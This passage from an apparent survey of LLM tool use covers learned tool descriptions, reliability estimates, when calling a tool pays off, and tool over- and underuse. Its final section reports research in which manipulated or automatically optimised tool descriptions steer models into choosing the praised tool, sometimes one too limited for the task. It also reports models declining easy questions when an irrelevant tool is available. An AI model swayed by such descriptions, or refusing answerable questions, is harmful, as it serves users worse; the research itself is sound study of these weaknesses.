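Adding missing facts requires calling the tool. In *LLMs in the Imaginarium* (2024), a language model imagines a user's request, tries to fulfil it with the tool, and reflects on the result before the next trial. But a model that has not yet learned how a tool works may imagine requests the tool cannot fulfil.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PLAY2PROMPT*, reverse the order and look for a valid call first.

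1. A language model reads the existing documentation, tries some inputs, and uses the replies and error messages to correct them until it has several valid calls.
2. For each valid call, it writes a question that the call would answer, along with the answer. If a weather tool accepts "New York" and returns 72°F, the question might be how warm it is in New York.
3. It scores these examples for clarity and favours those that the coordinator gets wrong with the original documentation, because they reveal what the documentation lacks.
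4. It rewrites the documentation in light of the coordinator's errors, tests each new version on the examples, and keeps the best.

The coordinator then receives the new documentation and some of the examples. Giving both to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model raised its average accuracy from 85.9% to 92.9% on the part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard where the functions can be run. The new documentation alone raised it to 89.9%, and the examples alone to 90.8%. GPT-3.5 gained more when the original documentation was thinner. It improved from 87.0% to 92.5% with the original parameter descriptions, and from 77.8% to 87.3% after Fang and colleagues randomly deleted about half of them.

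Play2Prompt doesn't need tasks with known answers, because it uses the tool's own outputs as the answers. This is also its main weakness with an opaque agent, because it can learn how to get a reply but can't tell whether the reply is true. If the weather service returns yesterday's temperature, Play2Prompt will produce a clear question, a valid call and a wrong answer.

*From Exploration to Mastery* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents DRAFT, which also tests tools one at a time but divides the work among three roles. An explorer writes a request and calls the tool. An analyser compares the reply with the documentation and suggests changes. A rewriter makes the changes and proposes what to explore next. In one example, the explorer looks up a person in a film database and receives a record with dates of birth and death. The rewriter removes a stray link from the documentation and adds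 a list of the fields the tool returns.

The explorer must discard any request that is too similar to an earlier one, which pushes it towards unusual inputs and errors. Exploration stops when two successive versions of the documentation are nearly the same, but the text may still be wrong, since the explorer may only have stopped finding anything new. Language models preferred the revised documentation in 77.5% to 92.5% of comparisons on three collections of tools, though they could also prefer documentation that is fluent but wrong. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) adopts DRAFT in its design for a search system.

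To rewrite tool descriptions, Hasan and colleagues ran each tool on at least one request that should work and one that should return an error or nothing. For instance, a request for a company's share price on a single day returned an empty result because the tool needs a range of dates. A coordinator might take this to mean that no prices exist. Once the description includes the rule, the coordinator can ask for two days instead.

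With the fuller descriptions, the success rates of four models on 231 tasks rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points. Three of the four models also took more steps per task, and the median change was a 67% increase. One model's success rate on financial tasks rose from 40.0% to 72.5%, but success rates fell in four of the 24 combinations of model and subject. Two of these declines were in web search, where the researchers had also replaced the original benchmark's search server, so the new descriptions may not have caused them.

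### Learning from whole tasks

Some behaviour appears only when a coordinator uses tools together. One tool may work only after a call to another, and a search result may look good until the next step needs a fact that it lacks. Testing every tool separately also wastes calls on tools that no task requires. ToolObserver, the method that Hallinan and colleagues propose alongside OpaqueToolsBench, learns instead from the trajectories of real tasks. It has an offline mode for tools that many tasks share:

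1. **Exploration.** The coordinator attempts a set of training tasks with the current descriptions, which may be empty at first. The software records every call and reply.
2. **Batch analysis.** Another language model, the editor, reads the trajectories in batches of ten, together with the correct answers or another measure of success. It looks for patterns that distinguish good calls from bad ones and proposes new descriptions for each batch.
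3. **Merging.** The editor compares the proposals from all the batches and keeps the patterns that recur. The instructions for chess tell it to treat behaviour that appears in only one or two analyses as probable noise.
4. The coordinator tries the tasks again with the merged descriptions, for up to three rounds.

The online mode is for tools that the coordinator first encounters in a test task. The coordinator attempts the task, the editor uses the replies and error messages to revise the descriptions, and the coordinator tries again. This repeats until the editor has nothing to change, up to a limit of ten rounds. The editor does not see the correct answer, which the researchers use only for the final score.

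Offline learning therefore requires end-task supervision, like the training methods in earlier sections, but it changes text instead of weights. It is also prone to spurious chains, because merging only removes coincidences that are confined to one batch, not systematic ones.

### The three environments of OpaqueToolsBench

The first environment, BFCL-Opaque, has 150 simple tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, such as finding the current weather or the area of a polygon. Each task comes with two to four functions under names like function_1. In the hardest version, the coordinator gets only these names. The other two versions add either a description of each function or the names of its parameters. Every task has its own functions, so ToolObserver works online.

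In the chess environment, the coordinator chooses one of several tools at each turn, and the software plays the move that the tool suggests. One set of tools contains specialists for the opening, the middlegame, the endgame and the late endgame. Each plays at a strength of 2400 on the Elo scale, which rates chess players, in its own phase and makes random legal moves in any other. The other set has three engines with strengths of 1200, 1800 and 2400. All the tools start with the same uninformative description. ToolObserver learns offline from 200 positions, playing ten moves from each and then having the chess program Stockfish evaluate the result. The test uses 1,800 other positions.

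The third environment, BrowseComp Domains, has 830 difficult questions that require many searches in a fixed collection of documents. Hallinan and colleagues divided the collection by subject among nine anonymous search tools. A second version adds a tenth tool that searches the whole collection. ToolObserver learns offline from 83 questions with known answers, which leaves 747 for testing.

On the function calls, ToolObserver performed nearly as well as complete documentation allows. With GPT-5 as coordinator and only the function names to start from, it solved 80% of the tasks, compared with 44% for Play2Prompt and none for EasyTool, which had no text to condense. Play2Prompt also tested hundreds of functions in advance, which took about 1.7 million tokens, 7.5 times as many as ToolObserver used.

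When GPT-5 had descriptions but no parameter names, it initially solved no tasks because it kept calling the functions without arguments. ToolObserver raised its success rate to 86%, compared with 95% with the true documentation. The coordinator was tested on the same task it had just practised without access to the answer, so these results do not show whether the new descriptions would help with a different question to the same function.

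The gains in chess and search were smaller. The chess figures are the percentage of turns on which the coordinator chose the best tool, and the search figures are the percentage of correct answers.

| Environment and coordinator | Starting text | EasyTool | Play2Prompt | ToolObserver | True description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess phases, GPT-5 | 23.5 | 23.2 | 35.8 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| Chess phases, GPT-5-mini | 24.9 | 25.8 | 19.5 | 32.1 | 52.8 |
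| Chess strengths, GPT-5 | 24.9 | 24.9 | 0.25 | 29.1 | 100 |
| Chess strengths, GPT-5-mini | 25.7 | 25.5 | 22.7 | 28.4 | 100 |
| Nine search tools, GPT-5 | 18.1 | 18.9 | 17.9 | 21.9 | 22.5 |
| Nine search tools, GPT-5-mini | 3.1 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 9.7 |
| All ten search tools, GPT-5 | 21.8 | 17.1 | 15.8 | 22.1 | 27.8 |
| All ten search tools, GPT-5-mini | 9.7 | 8.2 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 12.6 |

With the phase specialists, GPT-5 at first chose among the four tools about as well as chance. Even the true descriptions raised it only to 64.4%, perhaps because GPT-5 has to count the pieces on the board to know which phase the game is in. ToolObserver closed 41% of the gap between these two levels and raised GPT-5's playing strength from 728 to 1020 Elo, compared with 1411 for the true descriptions.

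With the three engines of different strength, 29.1% is worse than random choice, which would pick the best engine a third of the time. The coordinator's rating still rose from 1572 to 1756, so it presumably chose the 1800 engine over the 1200 one more often. Play2Prompt's figure was 0.25% because its description of the 1800 engine was more detailed than that of the 2400 engine, so the coordinator almost always chose the 1800 engine.

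In search, ToolObserver's gain depended on which tools were available. With nine specialised tools, it brought GPT-5 within 0.6 points of its score with the true descriptions and cut the average number of searches from 10.0 to 6.3. With the general search tool added, the gain was only 0.3 points, or about two questions out of 747. This is 5% of the gap and well within chance variation, though Hallinan and colleagues describe it as a significant portion. The gain may be smaller because a coordinator with a general search tool can manage without the specialised ones, so its trajectories contain less evidence about them.

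### Why a signature is easier to learn than a habit

A function's signature is the list of inputs it takes and their types. It is short and the same for every task, and a mistake usually produces an error message. For example, a failed call might return the error that a required argument called "city" is missing, and the next call shows whether adding it worked. In the hardest version of BFCL-Opaque, ToolObserver with GPT-5 needed only 3.4 rounds on average.

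Search engines rarely report errors. The search tools in BrowseComp Domains return passages for almost any query, and it may take several more calls to tell whether those passages are useful. If the final answer is wrong, the cause may be the choice of tool, the wording of the query, or a document missing from the part of the collection that the tool searches.

The chess specialists cause the same difficulty, because a random move is still legal. ToolObserver's learned descriptions show how this can mislead an editor. It described the middlegame and endgame specialists as suited to roughly the right positions, but it described the opening specialist as best in simplified positions, especially endgames, where that specialist actually moves at random. It presented the 2400 engine as a solid defender and the 1200 engine as good at spotting tactical opportunities, without mentioning that the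 2400 engine is much stronger. Hallinan and colleagues take such descriptions as evidence that ToolObserver learns when to use each tool. That is fair for some of the phase specialists, but not for the opening specialist or the three engines.

The coordinator makes one call per turn, so the editor sees what a tool did in a position but not what the other tools would have done there. A tool that the coordinator happened to use in bad positions can look like a specialist in defence. Running all the tools on the same position would separate a tool's effect on the outcome from the position's, much as Liu and colleagues' branching does for a coordinator's decisions. This is easy for chess and search but not for a tool that sends emails.

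Play2Prompt's description of the endgame tool included the alias "endgame_specialist", which gives away the tool's hidden speciality and may have contributed to Play2Prompt's 35.8% result with the phase specialists.

A learned description's similarity to the true one is a poor guide to how useful it is. In the hardest version of BFCL-Opaque, ToolObserver's descriptions with GPT-5 were less similar in meaning to the originals than Play2Prompt's (0.44 versus 0.51), but they led to almost twice as many correct answers.

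### Training a model to write descriptions

Every method that calls tools has to repeat the work for each new tool. Sometimes calling the tool is impossible, because it handles private data or takes actions that nobody wants to trigger as a test. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a separate language model to improve a description it has never seen from only the original text and the input schema. The coordinator's weights do not change.

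A coordinator worked on 2,189 synthetic requests using 991 web services, and a language model used the resulting failures to improve the services' descriptions. A new model, Trace-Free+, then learned to write these improved descriptions. Early in training, it usually received the old description and a summary of the tool's past calls. Later examples increasingly left out the summary, so the model had to predict what the calls would have shown.

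One service scores how walkable a neighbourhood is. Its original description was just "Get Walk Score", and the explanation of one parameter came from an unrelated film service. Trace-Free+ added that latitude must lie between −90 and 90, that the format must be "json" or empty, and that the service should not be used for live traffic data. The latitude range is general knowledge, but the format rule is a guess, since the model never called the server. The rule would be worded just as confidently if the guess were wrong.

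Guo and colleagues tested the descriptions on thousands of tools that were not in the training data, with GPT-4.1 as coordinator. On requests that needed several steps, it completed 44.6% with the new descriptions and 33.5% with the originals. It completed 41.5% with descriptions from a language model that was given general guidelines for good documentation but no training, so training added about three points. On simpler requests, the guidelines alone did slightly better, at 61.6% against 60.7%. The test software made the correct call at each step even if the coordinator had chosen another, so early mistakes could not affect later steps.

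Guo and colleagues also tested the coordinator without this help and with more than 150 tools to choose from. In this test, the new descriptions raised the share of completed requests by a relative 61% on average. Clear descriptions plausibly matter more when many tools look alike. In the main test, EasyTool did worse than the original descriptions. Guo and colleagues attribute this to EasyTool's prompts, which its makers had tuned for older models.

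Trace-Free+ learns what good tool descriptions usually contain, such as valid ranges and which parameters belong together, so it suits tools whose documentation is merely poor. Like Tool-R0, it cannot discover a particular tool's quirks if the schema contains no sign of them.

### Estimating reliability from test questions

A description may also need to include how often the agent is right, which can be estimated directly by asking it questions with known answers. Suppose an agent answers 18 of 20 test questions correctly, and let r be its true reliability, the probability that it answers a question of this kind correctly.

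Before the test, a uniform prior treats every value of r between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability of 18 right and 2 wrong answers is proportional to r¹⁸(1 − r)², so after the test the plausibility of each value of r is proportional to the same expression. This is a beta distribution with parameters 19 and 3. In terms of the beta function B, its mean is

E[r] = B(20, 3) / B(19, 3) = 19/22 ≈ 0.86.

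In general, k right answers out of n give an estimate of (k + 1)/(n + 2). The estimate is a little below the observed 90% because the prior counts as one extra right answer and one extra wrong one. With 95% probability, r lies between about 0.70 and 0.97. Twenty questions are therefore enough to rule out a poor agent, but not to tell a good one from a very good one. ToolOrchestra bases each generated description on ten tasks, which leaves still more uncertainty.

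The estimate applies only to questions like those in the test. Suppose 15 of the 20 questions were about film directors and five were about awards, and both errors were about awards. The same formula then gives two very different estimates:

| Questions | Right answers | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | 15 of 15 | 16/17 ≈ 0.94 |
| Awards | 3 of 5 | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 |
| All | 18 of 20 | 19/22 ≈ 0.86 |

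The overall figure would badly mislead a coordinator whose tasks are mostly about awards. For a subject the test did not include, such as film budgets, the formula gives 1/2, which is the prior. Dividing the test into finer categories makes each estimate more relevant but bases it on fewer questions. Wording can matter as much as subject, because an agent that answers short, clean test questions may fail on the longer ones a coordinator writes.

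The calculation also assumes that r stays the same, but r may change if the provider replaces the model behind the service. Repeating the test would probably expose a large decline. An agent whose reliability had fallen to 60% would get 18 or more of 20 questions right only about 0.4% of the time. A decline to 80% is harder to detect, because the agent would still get 18 or more right about 20% of the time.

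## Deciding whether to call at all

An agent that is right 86% of the time is worth calling only if the coordinator would do worse alone. The coordinator also has to consider what the call costs, and whether a poor reply could spoil an answer that would have been right. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, divide the decision into three parts:

- need: whether the coordinator can do the task well enough without help;
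- utility: its score with the call minus its score without it;
- affordability: whether the utility justifies the price.

### When a call is worth its price

Let s₀ be the coordinator's score on a task without the call and s₁ its score with the call, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The utility is u = s₁ − s₀, and the call costs c. Neither score is available in advance, so the coordinator has to compare expected values: E[s₁] − c if it calls and E[s₀] if it does not. Calling is better when

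E[s₁] − c > E[s₀], which is the same as E[u] > c.

The price c has to be in the same units as the score. If a correct answer is worth 20 cents to the user and a search costs one cent, c is 0.05. *ToolGate* (2026) also treats the decision this way, as a value-of-information problem in decision theory.

Suppose the coordinator has many tasks and a budget for only K calls, each using the same amount of it. Its total score is the sum of all the s₀, which is fixed, plus the utilities of the tasks on which it calls. Swapping one of these tasks for another with a higher expected utility raises the expected total. The best plan is therefore to call on the K tasks with the highest expected utilities, leaving out any that are zero or negative.

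Here are five tasks with invented scores. The agent is a search engine, and a score below 0.9 without the call counts as need.

| Task | Without call | With call | Utility | Need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director of a film released last week | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.8 | yes |
| Film budget that the studio never published | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | yes |
| Plot of a little-known film | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 | yes |
| Cast of a famous film | 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.1 | no |
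| Description of a common colour | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | no |

The total is 2.7 without any calls and 3.5 with a call every time. Calling wherever there is need gives 3.8 but wastes a call on the unpublished budget. If calls carry no penalty, searching for the director, the plot and the cast is best and gives 3.9. With a penalty of 0.15 per call, searching for the cast is no longer worthwhile. With a limit of two calls, calling for the two highest utilities gives 3.8, while calling for the two lowest scores gives only 3.5.

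This calculation assumes that the utility of one call does not depend on other calls. In the Kill Bill example, finding the director's name is useless unless the coordinator also asks about his films, so it has to value the two calls together.

### No tool, always a tool, or the model's own choice

To measure both scores, Wu and colleagues ran seven models on every task, once without a tool and once with a required tool call. They also let each model choose whether to call the tool. The tools were Google search and a calculator, each with three sets of tasks.

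In the main search task, the models wrote a paragraph about each of 500 names taken from real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o split the paragraphs into separate claims and checked them on the web. The score is the share of correct claims. A paragraph without any claims, such as one that only admits ignorance, scores 0. The percentages in the table show how often the model searched.

| Model | No search | Always search | Own choice | Best choice in hindsight |
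|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

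Mistral never searched and Llama always did. GPT-5.5 searched nearly as often as it should have, but its score did not rise, which suggests it searched for the wrong names.

The hindsight column is an upper limit because it uses the better of two answers after GPT-4o has scored both. Some of the difference between the two answers is luck, especially for GPT-5.5, which ran with random sampling. If search had no effect and each answer were independently right 85% of the time, at least one of the two would still be right about 98% of the time. So no coordinator could gain all nine points between 0.85 and 0.94 by making better decisions.

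For GPT-OSS-120B, Wu and colleagues also sorted the answers into three score bands: up to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.9, and above 0.9. The model needed help with 350 names, and search moved 44% of these answers to a higher band. Of the 150 answers already in the top band, search moved 32% down. The bands are coarse, since an improvement from 0.2 to 0.8 does not count. Because an answer in the top band can only stay there or fall, noise in the scoring could account for some of the 32%.

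One real loss involved the name "Sky Blue". Without search, GPT-OSS described the colour and scored 1. The search results were about a women's team in New Jersey and Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues. With those results, the model wrote about the clubs instead and scored 0.58.

Requiring GPT-5.5 to search lowered its accuracy on a set of short factual questions from 65% to 57%. The calculator was more reliable. It raised Gemma's accuracy at squaring numbers of up to 40 digits from 1% to 100%. But Llama3.2-3B's accuracy at multiplying several smaller numbers fell from 17% to 0% with the calculator, because the model could not use it properly.

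Comparing no tool with a compulsory call misses the case where a tool is available but the model does not call it. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *When Tools Get in the Way*, using 500 easy questions in ten fields, each paired with a related tool that could not answer it. Six models answered 98.2% correctly without the tool but only 63.5% with it available. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of cases. For example, it could name the anemometer without a tool, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information.

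The effect varied greatly between models, and Grok 4.1 Fast lost nothing. Where it occurs, a coordinator that declines to call will do worse than its score without any tool suggests. Wu and colleagues' software avoids this problem by asking the plain question again after a model declines the tool.

### Why utility is harder to predict than need

The coordinator's owner can measure its need for help by running it without the agent on tasks with known answers. The utility of calling the agent also depends on what the agent returns and how well the coordinator uses it. If a search company replaces its index, the coordinator still needs help with the same questions, but the utility of asking may change for all of them. When the agent is opaque, the caller can't inspect its code or data to predict such changes.

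Need and utility are still related. No score can exceed 1, so the utility of a call is at most 1 − s₀, and a coordinator that already does a task perfectly cannot gain from a call. High need leaves room for a gain but does not guarantee one, as with the unpublished budget.

Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict need and utility from a model's hidden state, the numbers inside the network after it reads the question. They report the AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Across six open models and three search tasks, the AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.88 for need and from 0.53 to 0.82 for utility. Need was easier to predict in 13 of the 18 model-task combinations, but predictions of both were often weak. For Mistral on the main search task, neither classifier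 was clearly better than chance.

Adding the tool's description to the input of the utility classifier lowered its AUROC in 11 of the 18 combinations. This is not very surprising, because the description was the same general sentence about web search for every question and contained nothing about which questions the search engine handles badly. A record of past successes and failures by subject, like the estimates for directors and awards in the previous section, would be more useful.

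### What counts as a necessary call

Other studies from 2026 define necessity differently, which affects how much overuse or underuse they find. *RealControlBench* (2026) defines it using only the request and the tools. The model should call if a suitable tool is available and the user has given all the required inputs, ask if an input is missing, and otherwise abstain. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses another language model to judge whether a competent model could answer without the tool. Both definitions give the same result for every coordinator, although a small model may need a calculator where a large one does not.

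Three other papers judge whether a call is needed by whether the coordinator fails without tools. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a call as necessary if the model fails when it has to answer directly. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) counts a call as necessary if the model fails at least once in ten runs. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) calls a question simple if the model gets it right in at least half of eight attempts.

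If a model answers a question correctly nine times out of ten, a single attempt has a 10% chance of labelling a call necessary. Under Cheng and colleagues' rule the chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and under Zeng and colleagues' rule it is less than 0.1%. Cheng and colleagues' rule will therefore usually count it as underuse if the coordinator answers this question directly, while Zeng and colleagues' rule will nearly always count a call as overuse.

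Cheng and colleagues tested four small models on 4,000 arithmetic problems and found that, in 26.5% to 54.0% of cases, the models either failed to call a calculator they needed or called one they didn't need. Llama-3.2-3B missed needed calls on 39.0% of all problems and made needless calls on 15.0%, while Qwen3-8B missed 3.5% and made needless calls on 38.2%. On factual questions, however, Qwen3-8B made more missed calls than needless ones, so the same model can lean towards different errors on different tasks.

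Zeng and colleagues mainly found overuse of tools. Six commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, made almost as many calls on simple school mathematics problems (0.53 per problem) as on hard ones (0.58). Access to a Python interpreter raised their average accuracy on the hard problems from 16.4% to 46.0%, but lowered it on the simple ones from 93.2% to 86.4%. Sorting the problems by the models' results without tools exaggerates both changes somewhat, because lucky attempts put some problems in the simple group.

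Only some models overuse tools. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models tools along with questions they should answer without them. Most did not call the tools, but the Llama-3.1 models called them every time.

None of these definitions of need takes the agent's replies into account. They count a missed call as an error even if the call would not have helped, so the mismatch rates do not show how much accuracy a better policy would add.

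### Why models call at the wrong times

Zeng and colleagues argue that models misjudge what they can do alone. They estimated this ability from 1,024 attempts at each problem without tools, and found that models did not make fewer tool calls on problems they were better able to solve alone. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls even on problems it almost always solved unaided.

The same behaviour would occur if a model's internal state contained the right information but had little influence on the decision to call. Sun and colleagues tested for this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the hidden state just before the model starts its answer. The probe predicted whether a tool was needed with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. On average, it predicted this better than the models' own written reasoning did.

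Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a call was needed and another to predict whether the model would make one. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. In the layers just before the first word of the answer, the two directions were nearly at right angles, so a change along one had little effect on the other. When the model's action did not match the need, the need probe was usually right. Cheng and colleagues call this a knowing-doing gap.

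"Knowing" may be too strong a word. A probe is trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, and its success shows that the hidden state contains information about whether a tool is needed, not that the model judged that it needed one and ignored that judgement. In arithmetic, much of the difficulty can be predicted from the length of the numbers. Sun and colleagues' hard tasks include sums in the trillions and questions about invented people and events, which may also be easy to recognise. Cheng and colleagues' need probe worked less well on factual questions, whose difficulty is hard to predict from their wording, and Wu and colleagues' classifiers were weaker still on some real user questions. The evidence for a knowing-doing gap is therefore strongest where the difficulty is visible in the question.

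Training can also encourage needless calls. A reward for the final answer alone sets the penalty c for each call to zero, so any gain in accuracy, however small, justifies a call. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments with such a reward, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per problem. But the effect depends on the task. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) describes models trained to answer questions about images, which almost stopped using their tools under ordinary reinforcement learning while their accuracy improved.

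Yang and colleagues found that a model can learn to call a tool for an irrelevant reason. They trained it on 500 mathematics problems and 500 factual questions, which benefit from search, and placed a label resembling a web index entry before each factual question. When they then put the label before school mathematics problems, the model searched on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the label. Accuracy was almost the same in both cases (83.0% and 84.4%), so a test of final answers would probably not have revealed the extra searches.

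### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to ask the model to make fewer calls. Sun and colleagues tried this on 2,250 tasks at three levels of difficulty. The table shows the average change from the default prompt across six models, with changes in accuracy given in percentage points.

| Method | Calls per task | Accuracy, all tasks | Accuracy, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only if necessary" | −0.06 | −1.0 | −1.9 |
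| "Expensive, use sparingly" | −0.46 | −8.4 | −11.1 |
| The same, with reasoning first | −1.00 | −19.7 | −29.3 |
| Probe | −0.48 | −1.7 | −0.8 |

The mild instruction changed little, and the stronger one also suppressed calls that the models needed. Having the models reason first was even more harmful, partly because the Llama models often wrote that they would call a tool and then produced no valid call. In the last row, the software began the model's answer with a sentence stating whether it needed a tool, based on the probe's prediction. This avoided about as many calls as the stronger instruction, with a fifth of the loss in accuracy.

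Stating a price does not make a model keep to a budget. Wu and colleagues told models the price of a search and their remaining number of searches. Most models searched less as the price rose but still overspent. When the models had to work out how many searches they had left, none of them controlled their spending.

A prompt can help more when a model refuses to answer. Paturi and colleagues added a short instruction explaining that tools are optional and do not limit the questions a model may answer. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 59.4% to 93.8% on questions where a tool was available but not needed. But on questions where GPT-OSS-20B did need the tool, its tool use fell from 94.4% to 72.4% of cases, and its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 79.8%.

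The second kind of remedy penalizes calls during training, as Su and colleagues' reward for Orchestrator-8B did. Zeng and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and deducted 0.05 per call from the reward for correct answers. If a model is right 90% of the time without calls, making one call increases its expected reward only if the call raises its chance of success above 92.3%. Averaged over three mathematics tests, a 7-billion-parameter model's calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 per problem, and its accuracy fell from 51.9% to 50.8%. A 32-billion-parameter model's calls fell from 2.6 to 1.1, and its accuracy rose slightly.

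If the penalty for calling tools is too high, the model may stop calling them altogether. *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) gives a formal condition for this. When the largest average gain in accuracy from any tool is less than the smallest penalty for a call, every tool has a lower expected reward than answering directly, and training pushes the model away from all of them. Because these gains are averages, the model could also stop using a tool that helps greatly on a few rare tasks.

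Several papers therefore adjust the price to the task:

- *Translate-R1* (2026) trains a model to use a translation tool and charges for calls only after enough attempts without the tool have succeeded. A flat price would discourage translation equally for languages that the model can and cannot read.
- *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) allows some extra calls before charging. A task whose known solution takes four calls has a free allowance of six.
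- *ToolVision* (2026) pays a bonus for successful tool use on questions where earlier runs with and without tools showed a benefit, and none on ordinary questions.

The last method comes closest to rewarding utility, but it requires running each training question both with and without calling the agent, which means paying for many extra calls if the agent is a commercial service.

Yang and colleagues deducted 0.5 for each call that GPT-5 Nano judged unnecessary. Searches on labelled school mathematics problems fell from 40.1% to 0.2%, and accuracy rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. Search is never needed on these problems, so the result does not show whether the penalty would also suppress useful searches.

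Classifiers that control the call can correct individual decisions without retraining the coordinator. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) argues that prompts and explicit reasoning shift a model's overall tendency to call, whereas correcting only flagged cases can reduce false calls without losing needed ones. Cheng and colleagues used their need probe to force or block calls. On new arithmetic problems, this cut Qwen3-8B's mismatches between tool use and need from 41.6% to 9.4%, and on factual questions from 30.5% to 19.9%. These figures don't measure whether the model's answers were correct.

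Wu and colleagues' need classifier often improved scores by calling tools more. On the main search task, it raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.72 to 0.76, but the share of names searched rose from 30% to 72%. When searches were limited to 20% of the names, the model's own choices scored slightly higher than the classifier's, at 0.68 against 0.66. On word problems with large numbers, the classifier made Mistral use the calculator more, and accuracy fell from 51% to 43%. Mistral needed help with many of these problems, but its accuracy was only 28% when it had to use the calculator, so the calls had negative utility.

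These classifiers also need access to the coordinator's hidden state, so Wu and colleagues could train them for the six open models but not for GPT-5.5. Users of GPT-5.5 can only change the prompt or add a separate program that decides when to offer the model a tool.

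## Choosing among agents that describe themselves

A coordinator that has decided a call is worthwhile may find several agents offering the same service. It compares their names, descriptions and input schemas, all written by the providers. Nothing in MCP, A2A or ordinary function calling ensures that this text reflects how well an agent performs, and a provider can change either the description or the agent without updating the other. Even honest descriptions are often poor, and providers paid per call also have a reason to write whatever attracts calls.

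### How much wording matters

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, measured how a tool's description affects whether models choose it. They took 258 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard that need only one function, and let models choose between that function and a copy with an edited description. They ran every pair in both orders because order alone has a large effect. When both descriptions were the same, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of tasks and the second in 13.6%.

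The table shows how many times as often each model correctly used the edited tool as the original.

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the best tool, with a request to use it | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Claim of active maintenance | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Claim of 100,000 users | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Longer description | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Usage example | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Several edits combined | 12.2 | 11.2 |

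The usage example is the edit most likely to help a coordinator write a correct call, yet it had the smallest effect on GPT-4.1. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini was also swayed by edits, using the tool with the "best tool" claim in 87.2% of tasks and the original in none. But the effects of the edits do not simply add up, since o4-mini only slightly preferred the tool with the combined edit, by 45.4% to 37.8%.

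*TOOLTWEAK* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for wording that gets a tool chosen. A language model revised a tool's name and description over several rounds, based on how often the target model chose it. Each tool competed with four others that did the same job, listed in random order, so random choice would have selected it 20% of the time. DeepSeek's model chose the best versions 81.6% of the time, but Llama 3.1 chose them only 33.9% of the time. The selection rate still reached about 60% when the attacking model had no information about competing tools or users' requests. Text written for one model often worked on others too. Several models were most susceptible to text they had written themselves, which may be related to some coordinators' preference for models from their own family.

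Names matter as well as descriptions. Sneh and colleagues found that models could strongly favour one of two identical tools whose names differed only in a final digit. The tools in Faghih and colleagues' tests also had names ending in 1 and 2, but the numbering can't explain much of their result, because GPT-4.1 used the two tools nearly equally when only the tone of a description was changed.

### When praise beats ability

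If two tools are identical, a biased choice hurts the provider that isn't chosen but not the user. In Faghih and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 completed about 81% of the tasks correctly with or without the combined edit. Wang also tested cases where the praised tool was worse.

In each trial, GPT-5.4-nano or GPT-5.4-mini received one request and two tool listings, and had to call exactly one tool. Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance and tested each pair in both orders. Adding superlatives, claims of popularity, endorsements and promises of satisfied users all together raised a tool's share of calls by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. In subject areas held back for a final test, the same combination had a somewhat smaller effect, 35 and 31 points. A checkable specification, such as the grid resolution of a weather forecast, raised nano's share by 28 points, about as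 much as a single superlative.

Praise never made either model choose a tool that lacked the required region or language, but it did make both models choose tools with numeric limits too low for the task more often. Nano chose such tools in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with it, while mini's rate rose from 0% to 21%. The worst case was a request to handle a 300-megabyte file, with one tool limited to 5 megabytes and the other to 2 gigabytes. Nano chose the 5-megabyte tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it. When an email had to reach 120 people and the praised tool allowed three, nano chose that tool in only 20% of trials.

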